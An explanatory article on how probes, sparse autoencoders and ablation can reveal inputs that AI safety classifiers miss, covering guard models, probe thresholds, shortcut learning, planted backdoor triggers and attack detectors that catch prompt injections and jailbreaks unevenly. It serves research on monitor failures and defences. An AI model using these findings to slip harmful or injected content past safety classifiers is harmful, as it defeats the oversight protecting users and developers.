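# Using internal model representations to find inputs that safety classifiers miss

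## What safety classifiers do and how features are read from a model

A safety classifier is any component of an AI system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots rely on these classifiers to stop their models from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. All classifiers make mistakes, and a harmful input labelled harmless is a miss. The usual way to find misses is to run many test inputs and count the errors. Some researchers instead examine the network that produces the label. They look for features, which are internal quantities that rise and fall with concepts people can recognise, and use them to predict which harmful inputs the classifier will label harmless. How well this works depends on whether the features reveal misses and whether safety training has suppressed them before researchers look.

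### Three kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark comparison of 18 guard models, describes Meta's LlamaGuard series as a typical case, in which Meta trained its general-purpose Llama models further to output "safe" or "unsafe". A guard can be quite a different network from the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system at Anthropic in which a guard built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 screens the conversations of the larger Claude Opus 4. The guard computes its own internal numbers from the text and does not use those of Opus, so explaining its misses requires examining the guard itself.

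A probe is far smaller, often a single weighted sum. It takes as input the guarded model's activations, the vectors that the model computes at each layer while it processes the text. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Google's Gemini models prompted to do the same job. Their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

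The model's own refusal also counts as a safety classifier, because refusing a request in effect labels it harmful. Like a probe's label, this label depends on the guarded model's activations, but it emerges from the whole network rather than from a formula someone wrote down. Researchers have, however, found a single direction in the activations that strongly influences refusal.

Anthropic has tried a variant that separates the label from the refusal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking the model to assess the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. They also flagged 1% of harmless conversations. Because the comparison is with another classifier,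 the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

Real systems combine several classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safety-trained model, a linear probe that screens all traffic, and a combined probe and guard that checks only what the screening probe flags. The company's tests suggested that probe and guard catch partly different things, as one would expect of classifiers that depend on different networks.

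### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier can err in two directions. Besides misses there are false alarms, harmless inputs that it labels harmful. Each has its own rate with its own denominator:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful inputs labelled harmless}}{\text{all harmful inputs}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs labelled harmful}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

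The guard models that Wu and colleagues tested differed widely in their balance of false alarms and misses. Google's ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 produced many more false alarms than misses, while LlamaGuard-4 and WildGuard produced more misses. PolyGuard-8B was nearly even on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.58% and a false alarm rate of 9.11%.

Part of this leaning is a choice. A probe, and many a guard, computes a score and labels the input harmful if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ removes false alarms and adds misses; lowering it does the reverse. Kramár and colleagues made the choice explicit. They measured error rates on several validation datasets and picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of them:

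$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The miss rate had a weight of 5, the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, and the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic were weighted ten times as heavily as misses because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks. A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would block about 10,000 innocent messages to catch at most 100 attacks.

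Cunningham and colleagues had the same concern, so they set their guard's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their first-stage classifier, which uses less compute, could flag about 10% of traffic because its flags only send the exchange on for a closer look. Companies also adjust how much they block after a model's release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

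A threshold set on one dataset can also work poorly on another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and set the threshold to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts. On toxic prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught between 19% and 34%. A miss rate therefore depends on the classifier, the threshold and the test inputs. If a harmful input scores just under the threshold, lowering the threshold slightly will catch it. If it scores near zero, the classifier is not responding to whatever makes the text harmful, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag too many harmless inputs. Looking inside the network might be worth the effort for misses of this second kind.

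### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it produces one activation vector per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so it usually doesn't stand for one concept.

Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, trace this practice to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes high-level concepts such as factuality or harmfulness as linear directions. In symbols, an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

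$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature *i* in this text. To measure a feature one takes the dot product of *h* with its direction. There can be many more features than the vector has numbers, since a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They list counterexamples in which models encode information along curves or across interacting subspaces, and a method that looks only for straight directions can pass over these.

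**Difference between means.** The simplest way to find a feature needs two sets of text, A with the concept and B without it. One averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

In a toy network whose activations have two numbers, recipes might average (5, 2) and football reports (1, 2). The difference between these averages is *v* = (4, 0), so the "recipe direction" runs along the first number. A new text with activation (4, 7) measures 4 along that direction, which is closer to the recipe average of 5 than to the football average of 1.

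However, *v* contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, including length, tone and vocabulary. Tsatsos computed a direction from safe to unsafe prompts using XSTest, which reduces differences in vocabulary by including the same alarming words in both sets. For example, its safe prompts include a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and its unsafe prompts include one about killing a person.

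**A linear probe.** Here one fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* to labelled examples, so that

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for harmful text and near 0 for harmless text. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector *w* is again a direction, this time one that training has chosen for how well it separates the labels. The same object can thus serve as a working safety classifier and as an instrument for studying the model.

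A probe's score does not show what it has learned. Tsatsos compared probes on four models with a classifier that used only the letters of the prompt, measuring each by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. On XSTest, the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the text classifier. On OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and at their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that only sounded dangerous. These probes had partly learned to detect text that looks harmful, whether or not it is. A feature that predicts the label in training but is unrelated to whether the text is harmful is called a shortcut, and guard models can learn shortcuts too.

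**A sparse autoencoder.** Both methods so far require the researcher to name the concept in advance, which is awkward if the aim is to find a blind spot nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature,

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions $d_i$,

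$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

and training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big].$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

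Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. To work out what a feature stands for, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. They found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, others for errors in code, and others related to deception and dangerous content. The dictionaries were far from complete. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues add that a general feature can fail to activate on an example because a more specific feature has absorbed it. This matters when searching for inputs that a classifier misses, because the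 model may still represent the threat in a threatening message even if the dictionary shows no active "threat" feature.

### Ablation as a causal test

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To learn whether behaviour depends on a feature, researchers remove it while the model runs and compare the outputs. This is ablation. For a direction *w*, the operation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

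$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the toy network, ablating the recipe direction turns (4, 7) into (0, 7). To ablate an SAE feature, researchers subtract its contribution $f_i(h)\,d_i$. If a classifier's labels change after the ablation, this is evidence that they depended on the feature. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction and check whether the behaviour grows stronger.

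Barez and colleagues point out that if subtracting a feature's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use that feature, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. A change in behaviour is better evidence that the model uses the feature, but it is still imperfect, because the subtraction can also damage neighbouring concepts that share part of the direction.

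### Safety fine-tuning and the three senses of "suppressed"

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast corpus, and afterwards train it further to refuse or avoid harmful output. This later stage is safety fine-tuning. In its supervised form, people or other models write good answers to risky prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It minimises

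$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where π is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of it from before, and β a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Both objectives score only what the model writes. They don't require its activations to change in any particular way, so the model can learn to stop producing insults through different internal changes. For example, a feature for insults can be "suppressed" in three different senses.

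- *Removed*: the model no longer computes the feature. After training, even a fresh probe cannot tell from the activations whether a sentence is insulting.
- *Blocked*: the model computes the feature, but the feature no longer affects the output. A probe still detects the insult, yet ablating the feature or strengthening it leaves the reply as it was.
- *Dampened*: the same input activates the feature less. A sentence that gave a strength of 8 before training now gives 3, and whatever strength remains still influences the reply.

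What the method can still find depends on whether fine-tuning removed, blocked or dampened a feature. If the feature was removed, the method would have nothing to find in that model. A blocked feature would be useless for predicting refusals, but a probe could still use it as input. A dampened feature would leave a weaker signal, which might be too weak to trigger a refusal on some inputs. Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, so an old probe or dictionary may fail to find a feature that is still there, and that failure alone is not enough to show removal.

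All of this applies only to the network that was fine-tuned. Safety training of the guarded model doesn't alter the weights of a separately trained guard, only the text the guard receives. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) used one fixed guard to score a model's answers before and after fine-tuning on harmless multilingual data. After fine-tuning, the guard flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts. In a blind reading of Korean answers to 94 prompts, one author marked 1 as unsafe before fine-tuning and 5 after, a difference that chance could explain, while the guard flagged 2 before and 11 after. The sample was small and had only one reader, but the results suggest that a guard's error rate can change even when its weights don't.

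A probe is more exposed to changes in the guarded model because its input is that model's activations. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to the chat models built from them. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.006 to +0.027, so the information the probes used was evidently still present in nearly the same form. The probes' threshold transferred less well to reasoning models made by further training on another model's worked solutions. False alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

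## From a feature to a test input: image and review classifiers

A feature helps to find misses only if it leads to a prediction about an untested input. Researchers developed ways to make such predictions on classifiers whose mistakes are harmless, mostly networks that name the object in a photograph. The full method has five steps: finding a feature that sways the label, guessing what in the input activates it, making inputs that contain that thing, comparing them with control inputs that lack it, and ablating the feature to confirm that it caused the difference.

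### A worked example

Suppose a film-review classifier computes three features, where praise and complaint each run from 0 to 1 and award is 1 if the review mentions an award and 0 otherwise. It combines them into a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{praise} - \text{complaint} + 1.2 \times \text{award}$$

A positive score means a good review. A researcher who has only the finished network doesn't know what the features stand for. She sees three directions in activation space that move the score by +1, −1 and +1.2, and she starts with the one that moves it most.

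To guess what this feature responds to, she reads the reviews that activate it most strongly and finds that they all mention an award. That is suspicious, because a critic can mention a film's award and still pan the film. Perhaps most of the training reviews that mentioned awards were favourable, so the network learned to use the mention of an award as a shortcut for recognising a favourable review.

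If so, a bad review that mentions an award should be classified as good. She takes a review with praise 0.1 and complaint 0.9, which scores −0.8, and adds a sentence about an award. The score rises to 0.4, and the classifier mislabels the review as good. To check whether any extra sentence would have done this, she instead adds an irrelevant one about the film's running time, and the score stays at −0.8.

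The sentence might instead have raised the praise feature, since winning an award is a nice thing to say about a film. To check, she leaves the sentence in the review and sets the award feature to zero. The score returns to −0.8, so the award feature accounts for the whole change. If the sentence had also raised praise by 0.3, the score after ablation would have been −0.5.

| Input | Score | Label | Score after retraining |
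|---|---|---|---|
| Bad review | −0.8 | bad | −0.8 |
| With an irrelevant sentence | −0.8 | bad | −0.8 |
| With an award mentioned | 0.4 | good | −0.7 |
| With an award mentioned, award feature ablated | −0.8 | bad | −0.8 |

The last column gives the scores after she retrains the classifier on counterexamples (bad reviews that mention awards). Retraining cuts the award weight to 0.1. No review scores below −1 without the award feature, so the old weight could change any review's classification from bad to good. The new weight can do this only for reviews that score between −0.1 and 0 without the feature.

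Real networks have thousands of features, few with an obvious meaning, and a feature's effect on the label depends on the rest of the input. Predictions made this way therefore hold only some of the time, and how often they hold is important.

### Predictions from inside image classifiers

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the features of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one activation vector from each. They then laid the vectors out on a plane so that similar ones sat close together, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average they generated a picture that would produce a similar activation. They also estimated how far each activation *h* supported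 each category *c*:

$$\text{attribution}_c = h \cdot \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_c$$

Here $\text{logit}_c$ is the network's raw score for the category, and the gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how fast that score changes as the activation changes. In the film-review classifier, the award feature's attribution would be 1.2 times its strength.

Comparing two similar categories on such a map can expose odd associations. Carter and colleagues found that one of the activations favouring "great white shark" over "grey whale" had a picture resembling the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". The map also gave some indication of an effect's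 strength. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan" only modestly, and pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original label's score less than the other pasted images had.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the predicted label in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the researchers picked the best corner and size for each photograph. The second figure overstates how well the patches work, because each photograph gets several tries. As a control, the researchers used patches of random noise to check whether the patches worked merely by covering part of the animal. They cautioned that they had tested only one network and that many pairs of categories yield no such patch. The two-in-five success rate therefore applies only to guesses that already looked promising. They also did not ablate the detector,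 so the evidence that it caused the errors is indirect.

Two years later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to written words about it. One responds to photographs of piggy banks and to images of the text "$$$". This suggested that writing on a picture could change the label CLIP gave it, even with the object in plain view.

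To measure this, Goh and colleagues printed text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success only if the predicted category came out on top and had not done so before. They had found three of the texts by looking at neurons:

- "trash" produced the label "waste container" on 95.4% of the photographs;
- "meow" produced "Siamese cat" on 46.5%;
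- "$$$" produced "piggy bank" on 36.4%.

These rates are good evidence that the text itself caused the misclassifications, because covering part of a dog might lower a classifier's confidence in "dog" but would be very unlikely to make it output "piggy bank". The wide range suggests that the neurons were more useful for finding words that would work than for predicting how well they would work.

Goh and colleagues also searched for such words without looking inside the network. They tried short category names one after another and found that "shark" worked on 62.2% of photographs. This brute-force search could find only category names, so it would have missed "meow", which they found by inspecting neurons.

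*Dyslexify* later traced CLIP's processing of written text to certain attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image. Ablating these heads, or switching them off, improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%. CLIP's errors on photographs with misleading text therefore depend on components that carry text. Examining single neurons can still miss things a network represents. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although its researchers had never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model's activations encoded this information as a direction or some more complicated shape.

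### How many faults the method finds

All these predictions began with a person noticing something odd. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, generated the hints by computer. They adjusted the activations of an image-generating network until the patches it produced made a classifier give a chosen wrong label. The patches that made it label bees as flies contained coloured circles. But a patch can also work through texture that people don't notice, so the circles were only a guess at the cause. To test that guess, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, next to a bee. The classifier's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

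The researchers demonstrated four such combinations. For most of them, they allowed themselves up to ten photographs of the object to paste, and they displayed the six images out of 50 on which the paste worked best. These results show that such errors exist, but not how often they occur, and the researchers described the evaluation as a proof of concept.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for real objects to paste into images. Their program recorded the classifier's activations for the generated patches and searched 265,457 ordinary images for those with the most similar activations. It dropped any image for which the target label was among the classifier's ten most likely, since pasting a printer to get the label "printer" would reveal nothing. It then tested the 300 most similar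 remaining images and kept the ten that worked best.

The program found working patches for all nine of the pasted-object errors that earlier researchers had published for ImageNet. It also found new errors that are easy to describe. For example, a cat next to an envelope makes the classifier label the image a carton. In a broad test on 5,000 pairs of easily confused categories, 6.9% of its 50,000 patches worked at least half the time. So did 10.4% of the control patches, which the researchers cut from photographs of the target category itself. Since even pieces of the right object usually fell below that threshold, 6.9% is a better result than it looks. When the categories were unrelated (clothing and traffic objects), only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time. The similarity of the two categories evidently matters a great deal, so a feature that changes the classifier's decision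 between similar categories may have no effect when the categories are very different.

None of these experiments could show how many faults a method misses, because nobody had a complete list of them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made such a list by planting 12 faults. They altered the training data so that a trigger would produce a fixed wrong label. For example, they relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Other triggers were small pasted pictures, or a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

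They then used nine methods to generate pictures from the network and asked 1,000 people to use them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but no method helped them find the style triggers. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures made directly from the network's output. The researchers thought this was probably because a network usually represents a trigger across several neurons, and many of the neurons they had picked showed things that had little to do with it. This is evidence against inspecting neurons one at a time, but not against looking for directions. The researchers also warned that planted faults tend to be strong associations, so natural ones may be harder to find.

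A year later they opened the problem to others. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported that one entry beat the 49% record and that two of the five entries identified all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret. One of these two, by Angus Nicolson, turned the name of a concept into a direction in the classifier's activation space and measured how strongly a step in that direction raised the score of a given label. It then compared this sensitivity with that of an ordinary ImageNet network and picked out concepts that affected only the tampered one. This method found even a trigger (a chair) that produced the wrong label just 17.6% of the time. The comparison requires a clean network, which developers rarely have when the flaw comes from their own training data. Style triggers remained hard to find.

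### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Generating test inputs is harder for text, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids the problem by having a language model propose the shortcuts. The model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.

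The main test case was MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model made 625 suggestions, of which ten remained after deduplication, code checks and the statistical filter. One was that the two sentences share more than two words, which is associated with "follows", and another was that the second sentence contains a negation, which is associated with "contradicts".

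A pattern in the data need not affect the classifier, so the next stage is a screening test. It looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the true label *y* differs from the label *k* that usually goes with it. On film reviews, these would be the bad reviews that mention an award. The test measures how often the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}$ is nevertheless *k*,

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid \text{pattern present},\; y \neq k),$$

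and compares this with the rate $r_{\text{absent}}$ in a control group without the pattern. A standard two-proportion test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain:

$$z = \frac{r_{\text{present}} - r_{\text{absent}}}{\sqrt{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $\bar r$ is the rate across both groups combined. All ten patterns passed on both BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used text networks.

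Texts that share a pattern may also share other things, so Ravuru and Srivastava followed the screening with an experiment. A language model rewrote each text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The line of code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the meaning was unchanged. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if the classifier's probability for *k* fell by enough on average and the fall was statistically significant.

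This experiment confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points. The pattern with the strongest link to a label in the data was not confirmed on either network. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to suggest that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. A lack of data may also explain the result, since the pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions and the average fall in probability was still 7.4 points.

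On real film reviews, the experiment confirmed none of the patterns tested. The statistical filter had picked out words such as "stupid" and "superb", but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 5 patterns tested on one dataset or the 8 on another. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. A rewrite that keeps the opinion must express it in other words, and BERT could evidently classify the reviews from those too. They ran this check on one network and one training run.

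They also tested a classifier that detects toxic comments. All ten patterns passed, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points. Six of the patterns were mentions of religious, racial or sexual groups, which suggests that the classifier raises false alarms on harmless comments about these groups. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are relevant to whether a comment is toxic. The experiment can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether that pattern is a shortcut.

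UNMASK finds and confirms shortcuts from the training texts and the classifier's labels and probabilities, without reading its activations. The rewrites take the place of ablation, but a rewrite can change other things besides the pattern. Only the repair stage uses internals, since some of the methods that Ravuru and Srivastava compared retrain the last layer or erase directions from the activations. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points on a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. UNMASK would miss a shortcut based on topic or style, even if the classifier computed a clear feature for it, because such a shortcut is hard to write as a line of code.

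## Attack detectors that learned which dataset a prompt came from

Attack detectors are likely to learn shortcuts of this kind. These are safety classifiers that flag prompts meant to misuse or hijack a language model, and developers usually train them on several public datasets combined. Many of those datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and each has its own format. A classifier can therefore label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. It would do well on new prompts from the same datasets but might miss attacks from elsewhere.

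### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for linear probes. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the last token of the user's message. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (role play or similar framing used to get around a model's refusals), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email). For the main test, Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both.

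Researchers usually evaluate such a probe with cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. Each test part therefore contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts. Fomin compared this with the stricter test of training the probe on 16 of the 17 datasets, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

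The measure was again AUC, which here is the share of random pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt that the probe ranks correctly. In cross-validation the Llama probe reached 0.996, so it misranked about 4 pairs in 1,000. With whole datasets held out, it reached 0.912, or about 88 misranked pairs in 1,000. Probes on three other models also did worse on held-out datasets, and the drop ranged from about 8 to 17 points.

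| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin computed the held-out figure. AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. The best threshold was 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another. But ranking could also be poor within a single dataset, with an AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections.

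Detection rates varied widely by model and dataset. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. The good result on AdvBench seems to have depended on similar data in training. When Fomin held out both datasets together, the detection rate for the two fell by 26.5 points, to 44.6%.

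### The retention score

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin trained another probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. The SAE for Llama has a dictionary of 131,072 features, and the probe gives each feature *j* a coefficient $w_j$, positive if the feature counts towards "malicious". Fomin then retrained the probe without each dataset *i* in turn and compared the new coefficient $w_j^{(-i)}$ with the original:

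$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature's retention score, *r*, is the smallest ratio of its coefficient with one dataset left out to its coefficient when the probe trains on all the datasets. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 0.8 with all the datasets, 0.7 without dataset A, and 0.1 without dataset B. The ratios are 0.875 and 0.125, so *r* = 0.125. Most of the feature's weight depended on dataset B. A feature that predicts attacks equally well in every dataset would have a score near 1.

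Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These percentages are rough because they depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a researcher who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for sound evidence of an attack.

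A low score doesn't prove that a feature has no bearing on harm, either. Nearly all the password-extraction attacks came from one dataset, Mosscap, and Fomin traced six shortcuts to it. A feature for requests to reveal a password would lose its coefficient if Mosscap were left out of training, because the probe would have almost no such attacks to learn from. The score would be low both for a quirk of one dataset and for a real sign of an attack that only one dataset contains, so someone has to read the texts that activate the feature to tell which it is.

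Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. An attack detector could therefore use this information, but the result doesn't show whether it does.

### Whether the shortcuts cause the errors

If the shortcuts cause the poor results on new datasets, ablating them (setting them to zero) should change those results. Fomin ablated the 14 shortcuts on Llama, and the average AUC on held-out datasets that contain both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor results.

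However, the ablation left dozens of shortcuts in place, because 43% of the 200 features with the largest coefficients scored below the cut-off. The result rules out a small set of bad features as the whole explanation, but the probe may still rely on dataset identity through many features at once.

A broader intervention gives some support for that. Before training the attack detector, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The detector had evidently been using some of the removed information, which was useful on balance. The effect varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin thinks the directions for "which dataset" and "attack or not"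 partly overlap, so removing the first also removes part of the second.

This would explain why standard remedies helped so little. Fomin tried seven, including removing directions. Another, adversarial training, trains a second network to identify the dataset while the first is trained to prevent this. It added 0.4 points of accuracy, with unstable results on individual datasets. Giving some datasets or kinds of attack more weight in training lowered accuracy by up to a point. Setting the 22 shortcuts on Gemma to zero worked best, adding 0.7 points. Fomin did not search exhaustively for good settings, but no remedy came close to closing the gap.

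Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor with an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short. That interest matters most for the paper's comparison with guard models, which also rely on shortcuts. At a 3% false alarm rate, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect prompt injections and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, though LlamaGuard did far better on plain harmful requests (97.4% against 63.9%). The main finding, however, reflects poorly on Fomin's own probes, and researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions using other methods.

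### Word counts and conversation length

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models, each time with harmless prompts from one dataset and malicious prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in their training data. Fomin's probe did much better on AdvBench, probably because it was trained on many more datasets, including HarmBench.

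They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short runs of words. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so this result shows how easy the usual test is, but not that the probes also rely on word frequencies.

In the next experiment, a language model replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When the language model then paraphrased the same prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Alarming vocabulary also had an effect, with the probes raising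 false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

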